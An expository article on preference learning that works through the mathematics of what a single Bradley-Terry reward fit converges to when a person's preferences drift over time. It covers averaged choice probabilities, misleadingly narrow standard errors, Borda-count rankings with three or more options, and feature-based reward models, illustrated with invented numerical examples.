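# What a Fixed Reward Estimate Converges to When Preferences Change

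## One reward fitted to many choices, and what changes over time

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from their choices. The program produces a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to options a person likes better. A computer system can then use those numbers to choose on the person's behalf. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores.

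Most RLHF pipelines train a single reward model on all the comparisons together, but *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) points out that one person's judgements can shift with experience, context and goals. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), preference-learning methods in general assume that people have stable preferences that questions can reveal, while psychologists have found that people often construct their preferences as they answer. A fixed reward estimate is a reward function fitted to all the data as if preferences had not changed.

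### From choices to a reward

The simplest data are pairwise comparisons. Suppose an assistant can answer briefly or at length, and a user picks the version she prefers. If the brief answer has reward $r_A$ and the long one $r_B$, the reward gap is $\Delta = r_A - r_B$. The Bradley-Terry model turns this gap into the probability that she picks the brief answer:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

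Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every gap unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

Zermelo published the model in 1928 in a study of chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects some two dozen derivations. One assumes that odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Applying this rule to all options gives one number per option and the formula above. Another derivation assumes that a person perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. When the errors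 follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model.

To get from choices back to rewards, statisticians use maximum likelihood: they pick the rewards under which the observed choices would have been most probable. For a single pair the answer fits on one line. If the user chose the brief answer $k$ times out of $n$, the best estimate sets the model's probability equal to the observed share, which gives

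$$\hat\Delta = \ln\frac{k}{n-k}$$

With 88 brief answers out of 100, the estimated reward gap is 1.99. With 100 out of 100, no finite estimate exists, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. For many options, Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for a finite estimate: however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other at least once.

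The formula uses only the number of times the user chose each option and ignores the order of the choices. A user who mixed her 88 brief and 12 long choices at random therefore gets the same estimate as a user who chose brief 88 times in a row and then switched to long for good. The same holds with more than two options. Once we know which pairs people compared, the Bradley-Terry fit uses only each option's number of wins. Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that the model can be derived from this property.

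### The rationality coefficient

Some people choose more consistently than others, and some questions are harder to answer. Researchers allow for this with a rationality coefficient $\beta$ that multiplies the gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

At $\beta = 0$, the person picks either option with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows, they pick the better one almost every time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many implementations leave $\beta$ out, which amounts to setting it to 1. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a constant $\beta$ for all raters and comparisons as the norm, and propose lowering it wherever a language model flags a judgement as possibly biased.

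Comparisons alone determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap. A gap of 2 with $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 with $\beta = 2$, and a gap of 4 with $\beta = 0.5$ all give a choice probability of 88%, so more comparisons cannot distinguish them. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that if several people judge the same pair, we can tell how consistent each is relative to the others. The common scale is still undetermined. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves the same limit for whole sets of overlapping comparisons. The rewards are determined only up to a shift and one overall scaling, which the raters' coefficients can absorb.

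The scale has to come from something outside the comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward, asked them to choose as if it were their own, and fitted $\beta$ to their choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, face the same problem in a model where the noise may differ from answer to answer, because multiplying all rewards and all noise by the same number doesn't change any choice probability. They remove the ambiguity by adding labels that record whether each answer clears two fixed quality thresholds.

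Without such calibration, $\beta$ may be set too high or too low, and Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that too high a value damages the inferred reward much more. When $\beta$ is high, every slip counts as strong evidence, because the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially in $\beta$ whenever the person picks the worse option.

The ambiguity matters when choices change over time. If the share of brief answers falls from 88% to 73%, the user's preference may have weakened from a gap of 2 to a gap of 1. Or she may have the same preference but be answering half as consistently, perhaps because she is tired.

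Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same reasoning to behaviour in a sequential task, such as driving a route or steering a robot arm. The task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The learner sees the states and actions but not the reward, so it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a reward function produces behaviour. The first work assumed that people act optimally, but the field soon moved to the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action, including reward from later steps. With two options and no later steps, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the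 Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that popular IRL methods also fit by maximum likelihood. They study the problems that arise when the behavioural model is wrong, for instance because people give too much weight to the near future.

### Letting the reward depend on time

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, replace the fixed reward with one that depends on the time $t$ of the choice. The choice probability becomes $\sigma(\Delta_t)$, where $\Delta_t$ is the reward gap at time $t$. Preference drift is any change over time in the reward function behind the choices. The causes they list are new information, social influence and changes in who answers the questions. The last can make the data drift even if no individual changes her mind.

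Drift can take several forms. In a sudden switch, one reward applies up to a certain date and another applies from then on. Son and colleagues build such data by labelling answers with one reward model before a change point and a different one after it. In a steady trend, the reward changes a little at each step. They simulate this by moving gradually from the survey answers of people in the United States to those of people in Brazil, Japan or Germany over 100 time steps.

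Preference trends need not continue indefinitely. *PEARL* (2026), which proposes a way to forget outdated preferences selectively, tests a drift in which three quarters of the users reverse their preferences over three rounds of training and then stop changing. It rejects endless drift at a constant rate as unrealistic, arguing that preferences settle after a transition, but only data on people can confirm this. In the formula for the reversal, the gap is $(1-2\alpha)$ times its old value when a share $\alpha$ of the reversal is complete. A person whose preferences reverse gradually is therefore nearly indifferent around the halfway point, a stage that a sudden switch skips.

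In a cycle, the preference repeats, as when someone wants brief answers on working days and long ones at weekends. In a random walk, the preference moves a small random amount from its previous value at each step, with no tendency to return to where it started.

Unlike all of these, induced drift is caused by the system that learns or serves the preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this as a decision process in which the person's reward function at the next step depends on the system's action at the current one. The resulting path may look like a switch, a trend or anything else, so one cannot identify the cause from the shape of the data. Elicitation can also cause drift. If people construct preferences while answering, a program that asks many questions shapes part of what it measures.

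Here is an invented numerical example of these shapes. Each row follows one reward gap that starts at +2, with one choice a day for 400 days.

| Drift | First day | Average | Last day | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to −2 after day 300 | +2 | +1 | −2 | 4 |
| Steady trend down to −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Ten smooth cycles between +2 and −2 | +2 | 0 | about +2 | about 80 |
| Random walk, 0.1 up or down each day | +2 | +2, give or take 1.2 | +2, give or take 2 | about 40 |

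The last column is the quantity that theorists limit when they want results for drift of any shape. A variation budget is an upper limit on the total change over the whole period. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, introduced it for problems in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among $K$ options whose average rewards $\mu_t^k$ move:

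$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \le V_T$$

The budget $V_T$ limits the total change over time, counting only the option that changes most at each step. Son and colleagues limit the change in a reward function's parameters in the same way, but they add up the distances between successive parameter vectors.

The budget is general enough to cover both continuous change and abrupt shocks. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of 3, either spread over the whole period or used up in its first third. But the budget ignores the direction and pattern of change. In the table, a cycle uses twenty times as much of it as a permanent reversal, though the cycle is perfectly predictable and returns the person to where she began. A random walk's total change grows in proportion to the length of the period, while its typical distance from the start grows only with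 the square root of that length. Son and colleagues also assume that the budget is a known constant, but someone who observes only choices cannot measure it directly.

### Three things to want from the estimate

If the reward changes over time, "the reward" no longer refers to one thing, and there are at least three candidates for what an estimate should return.

The current reward is the natural target for a system that is about to act. Son and colleagues aim at it, but they train a model once and then deploy it unchanged, so later users get a model fitted to preferences they held in the past. An average over the period suits someone who wants to describe a person or a population, or who believes that preferences merely fluctuate around a stable value. The initial reward matters to anyone who suspects that the system caused the later preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of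 Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. Which of these preferences should count is a normative question that no fitting method can settle.

A fixed fit need not return the user's initial, average or current gap. In the table's switch example, she picks the brief answer with probability 88% on the first 300 days and 12% on the last 100, or 69% overall. The gap that matches 69% is about 0.8, but her initial gap was 2, her average gap 1 and her current gap −2. Under the steady trend, the fit does equal the average gap of 0, but only because the path is symmetrical.

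### Evidence about fixed fits under drift

Mathematical results can establish exactly what a fit converges to, how fast it converges, and how much reward a system loses by acting on it. These results hold only under their assumptions, and the answer can depend on which assumptions are made. For example, Hong and colleagues prove that a tiny error in the behavioural model can produce a very large error in the estimated reward. They also prove that, under a condition on how choice probabilities respond to the reward, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error.

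In a simulation, researchers know the true reward at every moment, so they can measure an estimate's error directly. They can also vary when a change happens or how large it is while holding everything else constant. But they choose the drift themselves, so a simulation in which a reward model supplies the labels can only show how a method performs under a given change. It can't show whether people's preferences change that way.

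In repeated-choice experiments, people answer the same question more than once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to an identical case 6 to 20% of the time. Because the question stays the same, differences between questions cannot explain the change. It is still hard to tell a new preference from a wavering one, because nobody can observe the reward behind an answer and the sessions spanned two weeks at most.

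Records of real behaviour, such as years of purchases or ratings, cover the long periods that experiments miss, and the choices in them have consequences for the people who make them. But over those years, prices move, new options appear and people's circumstances change. These are hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is not included in the reward model's input, and they may change people's choices even when their preferences stay the same.

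## What the fit approaches with unlimited data

If a person's preferences changed, a model with one constant reward is misspecified, meaning it cannot reproduce how she chose at every date. Its fit usually still converges to a definite value, called the pseudo-true parameter, as data accumulate. For choices between two options, we can write this value down exactly.

### The closest value in a wrong model

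The pseudo-true parameter is the value that brings the model as close as possible to the data in KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a person picks the brief answer with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the divergence for one choice is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when $q = p$. If the true probability is 88%, the divergence is 0.07 for a prediction of 73% and 0.33 for a prediction of 50%.

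*Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (Khatib, Harel and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the expected log-likelihood, because the other term in the divergence depends only on the true distribution. Maximum likelihood maximises the average log-likelihood of the observed choices, which approaches the expected log-likelihood as the data grow. So the fit approaches the pseudo-true parameter, provided only one value minimises the divergence.

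Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the Bayesian posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain more than one point. Huber (1967) proved the corresponding result for maximum likelihood. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the fit has a well-defined limit, which may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. For changing preferences, we have to work out what this limit is an average of.

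### With two options, the fit averages probabilities

Here is a derivation from first principles, followed by invented numbers. Suppose a user makes $T$ choices between a brief and a long answer. At time $t$ she picks the brief one with probability $\sigma(\Delta_t)$, independently of her other choices. We fit a single gap $d$ to all of them. The expected log-likelihood per choice is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sigma(\Delta_t)\ln\sigma(d) + \big(1-\sigma(\Delta_t)\big)\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\Big] = \bar p\,\ln\sigma(d) + (1-\bar p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

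where $\bar p$ is the average of the choice probabilities $\sigma(\Delta_t)$. The individual gaps have dropped out, and only this average matters. The last step is one that Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, use to prove that the fit recovers constant scores: $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$ is largest when $q = p$. The best single gap $\Delta^*$ therefore satisfies $\sigma(\Delta^*) = \bar p$, or

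$$\Delta^* = \operatorname{logit}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(\Delta_t)\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fit averages the choice probabilities and only then converts the result into a reward gap.

If a user's gap is +2 for the first 70% of the data and −2 for the last 30%, she picks the brief answer with probability 88.1% at first and 11.9% later, which averages to 65.2%. The fitted gap is $\operatorname{logit}(0.652)$, or about 0.63, which matches neither her mean gap of 0.8 nor her current gap of −2. A user with a weak but constant preference of 0.63 would produce the same share of brief answers, so an analyst could easily mistake the change for noise.

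The fitted gap can have the opposite sign from the mean gap. Suppose the gap is +6 for 30% of the data and −1 for the other 70%. The mean gap is +1.1, which favours brief answers. But the probabilities of preferring the brief answer are 99.8% and 26.9%, which average to 48.8% across the data, so the fitted gap is about −0.05. With more than two options, the same averaging can change a whole ranking.

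This happens because a choice carries limited information about how strong a preference is. A person who slightly prefers brief answers and a person who cannot bear long ones both make one choice at a time, and the second can choose brief answers at most 100% of the time. If we replace the +6 with +100, the mean gap rises to 29.3, while the fit moves only from −0.050 to −0.047. So the fit behaves roughly like a vote among the user's past selves, in which a strong preference counts slightly more than a moderate one.

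To get the average reward, we have to reverse the order of the two steps. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) do this to rank language models in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. Their generalisation of the Bradley-Terry score first turns the choice probabilities for each context (here, a prompt) into log-odds, then averages the resulting scores over contexts. If we treated the date as the context, the same method would give 0.8 in the first example and +1.1 in the second. But it needs a choice probability for every date, which one choice a day doesn't provide unless we assume that neighbouring days are alike.

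The formula also averages over choices, not calendar time. Suppose the user's gap is +2 for the first 70% of a year and −2 for the rest, but the program asks three times as often in the later period. The later choices then make up 56% of the data, and the fitted gap is −0.19. The fit now favours long answers, even though her preferences changed in the same way as before.

### Several features, and when the questions come

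A reward model usually scores an answer by its features. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum, so the gap at time $t$ is $x_t^\top\theta_t$, where $x_t$ lists the differences in features between the two answers and $\theta_t$ holds the person's weights at that time. Setting the derivative of the expected log-likelihood to zero gives the score equation for the single weight vector $\theta^*$ that the fit approaches:

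$$\sum_{t} x_t\left[\sigma(x_t^\top\theta_t) - \sigma(x_t^\top\theta^*)\right] = 0$$

For each feature, the prediction errors must cancel once we weight them by the size of the feature difference. When all gaps are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$, and we can solve for the fit:

$$\theta^* \approx \Big(\sum_t x_t x_t^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_t x_t x_t^\top\,\theta_t$$

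This is an average of the weights the person held over time, with the matrix $x_t x_t^\top$ determining how much the weights at time $t$ count. This matrix depends on which features the question at time $t$ contrasted and how strongly. If the program asked mostly about length during some period, the person's weights from that period therefore strongly affect the fitted weight on length but have little effect on the other fitted weights.

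The formula is exact for least-squares fits, which researchers use in linear bandits. These are repeated decision problems in which a program sees a noisy numerical reward after each action. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) splits the error of such a fit, measured against the current weights, into parts due to drift, noise and regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) makes a similar split for sequential tasks in which older observations may count less. More data from the same mixture averages out the noise but leaves the drift part unchanged.

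If the questions come in random order, so that no topic is tied to a period, the least-squares fit concentrates around the plain time-average of $\theta_t$, as *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (2026) proves.

When the data are choices, fitting them in random order gives roughly the plain average of the weights only if the reward gaps between answers are small. In another invented example, the one feature is how much shorter an answer is, and its weight is +2 for 70% of the data and −2 for 30%. Half the questions, in random order, offer a length difference of 1 and half a difference of 3. The user picks the shorter answer 65.2% of the time in the first kind of question and 69.9% in the second. No fixed weight can produce both figures, because under a fixed weight, tripling the length difference triples the reward gap. The fitted weight is about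 0.32, which predicts 57.9% and 72.3%, while the mean weight is 0.8. If the weights are a tenth of the size, the fitted weight is 0.078, close to the mean of 0.08.

When the questions change along with the preferences, the fit can go wrong in stranger ways. Suppose the user cares only about brevity, with a weight of +2 in an early period and −2 in a later one, and is indifferent to warmth of tone throughout. In the early period the program compares brief, warm answers with long, cold ones. Later it compares brief and long answers of the same warmth. The fit has to satisfy two conditions:

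$$\theta_{\text{brief}} + \theta_{\text{warm}} = 2, \qquad \theta_{\text{brief}} = -2$$

The fit gives a weight of −2 on brevity and +4 on warmth. The fitted model predicts that she will choose a warm answer over an equally long cold one 98% of the time, but she has always been indifferent between the two. These weights never match her preferences, but they reproduce every choice frequency in the data exactly, so more data of the same kind would not correct them. If the program had mixed both kinds of question evenly through both periods, the fitted weight on warmth would have been zero.

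If the averaging used ordinary positive weights, the fit would always lie between the values it averages. Some early proofs about drifting linear bandits wrongly relied on a matrix version of this property. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) traces the error in one of these proofs to a claim that the matrix weights are always positive semi-definite (a matrix counterpart of non-negative), and gives a counterexample. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* finds a similar flaw in three earlier papers and gives a repaired bound. In the warmth example, with equally many questions in each period, the matrix weight on the early period turns a change of 4 in the brevity weight into a change of 4 in the warmth weight.

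Logistic fits have a related problem. Proofs about them usually assume that the true weights lie in some bounded set, because the logistic curve has a guaranteed minimum slope there. *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) shows that earlier work wrongly used this minimum slope at the fitted weights, which may lie outside the set. The fitted weights do lie outside it in the warmth example, where the true weight vector always has length 2 but the fitted one has length 4.5.

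### When the fit never settles

"Unlimited data" can mean more and more choices within a fixed period, as if many identical users went through the same change, or it can mean following one user for longer and longer. In the first case, the average choice probability has a limit, and the formula gives the fit. In the second, whether the fit converges depends on whether the user's average choice probability does. *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes* (Hjort and Pollard, 2011) makes this kind of convergence an explicit condition of its theorem for wrong models, requiring the average of the function being minimised to converge to a function with a unique minimum. Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on misspecification, notes that fits can fail to converge even when we seek only the best approximation to the truth.

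It is easy to construct a failure. Let the user's gap be −2 for one choice, +2 for the next two, −2 for the next four, and so on, with each phase twice as long as the one before. At the end of any long phase, that phase makes up half of the data. Adding the earlier phases with the same sign gives

$$\frac12 + \frac18 + \frac1{32} + \dots = \frac23$$

The average probability is close to 62.7% at the end of a positive phase and 37.3% at the end of a negative one, so the fitted gap keeps moving between about +0.52 and −0.52 forever. Hjort and Pollard prove a lemma that applies even without convergence. It bounds the distance between the minimisers of two nearby functions, as long as the second is not too flat around its minimum. The fit therefore stays close to the logit of the running average, even though that value never settles.

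The fit also has no limit when the gap follows a random walk, a less artificial case than phases of doubling length. By the arcsine law, a long random walk has most likely spent nearly all its time on one side of zero, and that side can change as the walk continues. Over an endless record, the fitted gap would rise above any given level and later fall below any given level. When the gap follows a regular cycle, its average settles after enough repetitions. If the gap moves symmetrically between +2 and −2, the fit approaches zero.

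After one permanent switch the fit does reach the new preference, because a fixed number of old choices becomes a vanishing share of the data. It takes a long time, however. Suppose the user makes 300 choices with a gap of +2 and every later one with a gap of −2:

| Choices since the switch | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.00 |
| 100 | +0.80 |
| 300 | 0.00 |
| 1,200 | −0.99 |
| 3,000 | −1.46 |
| 30,000 | −1.93 |

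The fit favours brief answers until the new choices outnumber the old ones. To come within 0.1 of the new gap, it needs about 69 times as many new choices as old. At one choice a day, collecting that many would take more than 56 years.

### Why the uncertainty shrinks anyway

Software normally reports a standard error with the estimate, and one might hope that it would be large when the choices come from conflicting preferences. But the usual formula doesn't measure conflict over time. Wu and colleagues show that the estimated variance of a Bradley-Terry fit depends on the number of comparisons and the fitted probabilities. For a single pair with $n$ choices, this gives a standard error of

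$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}}$$

In the 70/30 example, 10,000 choices give a standard error of 0.021 and a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.67. A hundred times as many choices would make the interval ten times narrower. Cui (2026) warns in *The Statistical Compass* that "a theorem may stabilize the wrong object." That warning applies here because the interval is correct about the pseudo-true parameter but excludes +2, −2 and the mean of 0.8, which are the values anyone might have wanted.

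After a permanent switch in preferences, the bias eventually shrinks faster than the standard error, because the bias is inversely proportional to the number of new choices and the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. But with 300 old choices, the bias stays larger than the standard error until the user has made about half a million new choices.

A Bayesian fit becomes overconfident in the same way. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under general conditions, the posterior concentrates near the points in the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalent result for a method that infers a user's reward weights from pairwise choices. The posterior concentrates on the minimiser of the expected log-loss,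 which is the true weights and noise level if the Bradley-Terry model holds and both are fixed. The method's nominal 90% intervals covered the true values 88.9% of the time with ten comparisons and 89.2% with 25. The data were simulated from the assumed model and prior, so these results are evidence that the method works for users with stable preferences, but they don't test it on users whose preferences change.

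The model treats the gap as an unknown constant, so every choice narrows the posterior, even one that conflicts with earlier choices. In the example with doubling phases, the fit after 16,383 choices is +0.52, with a standard error of 0.016. One phase later, after 32,767 choices, it is −0.52, with a standard error of 0.011. With a reasonably flat prior, the posterior mean and standard deviation are close to these values at both points, and each posterior rules out the other's estimate.

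Statisticians have a standard correction for misspecified models, the sandwich variance, which Khatib and colleagues credit to Huber. It has the form

$$\frac{1}{n}\,A^{-1} B\, A^{-1}$$

Here $A$ measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around its maximum, and $B$ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between observations. They are equal when the model is correct, and the expression then reduces to the usual variance. They can differ when the model is wrong, but if the observations are independent, the sandwich still gives the right spread of the estimate around the pseudo-true parameter, without changing the estimate itself.

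For a single pair, the sandwich estimator also leaves the standard error unchanged. Both $A$ and $B$ equal $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, because without their dates the pooled choices look just like tosses of one biased coin. In the example with length differences of 1 and 3, where the model visibly fails to match the pooled frequencies, the sandwich estimator widens the standard error by about 2%. The fitted weight is still 0.32, while the true weights are +2 and −2.

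The spread of the estimate also depends on what we assume stays the same when the data are collected again. Hjort and Pollard derive one variance for conditions that stay the same in every repetition and a larger one for conditions that are drawn afresh each time. Here, the condition is the date of each choice. If every repetition had the same 70/30 history, the estimate from 10,000 choices would have a standard deviation of only 0.014, so the reported 0.021 would be too large. If the date of each choice were drawn at random, 0.021 would be right.

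Neither case fits a person who might have changed her mind at some other time. If the switch is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, the share of brief answers has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across repetitions, but the usual formula and the sandwich estimator both give a standard error of about half a point. The larger figure cannot be estimated from a single record with one switch.

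One of the misspecification tests White proposed compares $A$ with $B$. For a single pair, $A$ and $B$ are equal in every dataset, so this test can never detect a change in preferences. Detecting one requires the dates. In the 70/30 example, an analyst who splits the record in the middle finds 88% brief answers in the first half and 42% in the second.

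## Three or more options and the Borda ranking

A single fitted reward gap can exactly reproduce the average choice probability between two options. With three or more options, the fitted rewards usually can't match every pair exactly, and they can rank one option first even though another beats it both in most of the data and under current preferences.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what this compromise is. They study hidden context in general, such as which annotator answered or which instructions the annotator followed. In one of their examples, a person's preferences depend on the day of the week or the month, but the estimated reward ignores the date. Preference drift has the same form, with the date as the hidden context.

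Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that the person picks $a$ over $b$, averaged over the dates in the data. The Borda count of $a$ is its average probability of being preferred to the $n-1$ other options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b)$$

The Borda ranking is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often, and a fit that can give each option any score. Under these conditions, the Bradley-Terry fit scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

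There is a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). Setting the derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the score $r_a$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b) = \sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

so each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Now add ½ to both sides, as if each option had also tied with itself. The left side becomes $f(r_a)$, where $f(x)=\sum_b\sigma(x-r_b)$ runs over all the options. This function is the same for every option and increases with $x$, so the option with more wins must have the higher score. The proof uses only the averages $p(a,b)$, so it doesn't matter how the preferences moved or how noisy the choices were on any one date.

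Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite solution without changing the ranking. The result is older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo and the theorem, in nearly this form, to a 2009 voting paper by Anderson and colleagues.

### How a third option changes the winner

In an invented example, an assistant can write in three styles, A, B and C. In the first 40% of the data the user ranks B over C over A, and in the last 60% she ranks A over B over C. She always picks the style she ranks higher, and each pair comes up equally often throughout.

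| Pair | Share in the data | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first. Yet the user picked A in 60% of the comparisons between A and B, and today she picks A every time. Without any comparisons involving C, the fit would have put A ahead of B by 0.41.

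The fit has too few free parameters to match the data. Only differences between scores matter, so with three options the fit has two free parameters for three choice probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the general count as $n-1$ free parameters for $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities, so ten options have 9 parameters for 45 probabilities. In the example, the fit underestimates A's win rate over B by 18 percentage points and overestimates A's win rate over C by the same amount, which keeps A's total correct. B's score is high because B always beats C. The scores stay finite because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B.

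More data would not remove these errors. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) tested this on simulated comparisons. They altered choice probabilities that followed a Bradley-Terry model so that no such model could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting rewards the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the target for both the original and the altered probabilities, but the average error in the choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original and 6.6 for the altered.

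When the person always picks the option she ranks higher, the Borda count is equivalent to her average ranking. B's average rank is 1.6, A's is 1.8 and C's is 2.6. A loses to B because A ranked last in 40% of the data, while B never ranked below second.

If the user's new ranking is permanent, A eventually comes first, but including C delays this. With only A and B, the fit favours A once the new choices outnumber the old. With C included, the new choices have to make up two thirds of the data. After 300 old choices, that means 600 new ones instead of 300. If the program offers eight nearly identical versions of C instead of one, the required share rises to 90%, or 2,700 new choices.

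Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones, and Halpern and colleagues consider them a particular problem for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. This method requires someone to choose how to measure the distance between answers.

### When some pairs come up more often

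A program may draw the two options for each question independently but draw some options more often than others. Halpern and colleagues also prove the theorem for this case, weighting each opponent by how often the program draws it. In the example, A overtakes B when C makes up less than a fifth of the draws.

When some pairs come up more often than others, no equally simple count gives the ranking. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit minimises a KL divergence that weights each pair by how often it comes up. Each option's predicted wins still equal its actual wins, but the options no longer face the same mix of opponents, so an option with more wins may not have a higher score. If 80% of the questions compare A with B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the fit puts A ahead by 0.29, whereas B was ahead by 0.31 when every pair was equally common.

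These weights would not matter if some set of constant scores matched all the choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that when such scores exist, the fit recovers the probabilities for every pair that comes up, however rarely. When preferences drift, such scores usually don't exist, so the ranking depends partly on the questions asked.

The results can be stranger when different pairs come up at different times. Suppose the program compares A with B only in the early period and A with C only in the late one. Then B always beats A, A always beats C, and B always beats C. All the data agree with the ranking B, A, C, which the user never held. If we swap the periods, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. With equally many questions about each pair, the fit gives all three styles the same score, although the user had a clear ranking at every moment.

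### When options share features

A reward model for text scores answers by their features, so it cannot set each answer's score independently. When scores can be set independently, an option that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score, because it has the higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that this guarantee can fail when the reward is linear in the features, even if the data include every annotator's choice on every pair.

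When the data comes from one person at different dates rather than from different annotators, a fit can score an answer too low even though the person has preferred it all along. Suppose a user puts a weight of +1 on brevity in 70% of the data and −1 in the rest, and a weight of +0.5 on warmth throughout. She repeatedly compares the same three answers in pairs. The first is long and neutral in tone. The second is 1 unit shorter than the first and also neutral, and the third is 3 units shorter than the first and 1 unit warmer. In every pair, she picks the shorter answer 70% of the time.

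The fitted weights are +0.58 on brevity and −0.58 on warmth. Given two equally long answers, the model would score the colder one higher, although she has always preferred the warmer one. The much shorter answer wins no more often than the slightly shorter one, and the model can fit this only with a penalty on warmth. In the previous section, a similar error arose because the questions changed along with the preferences. Here the mix of questions stays the same, but no question compares answers that differ only in warmth.

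### Averaging ratings instead of ranks

A program could ask the person to rate each option instead of asking which is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry fit with least-squares regression on such stated utilities. For each option, the mean rating minimises the average squared error, so regression converges to expected utility, which is the option's reward averaged over the hidden context. When the context is the date, this is the average reward over the period. Removing C doesn't affect the estimates for A and B.

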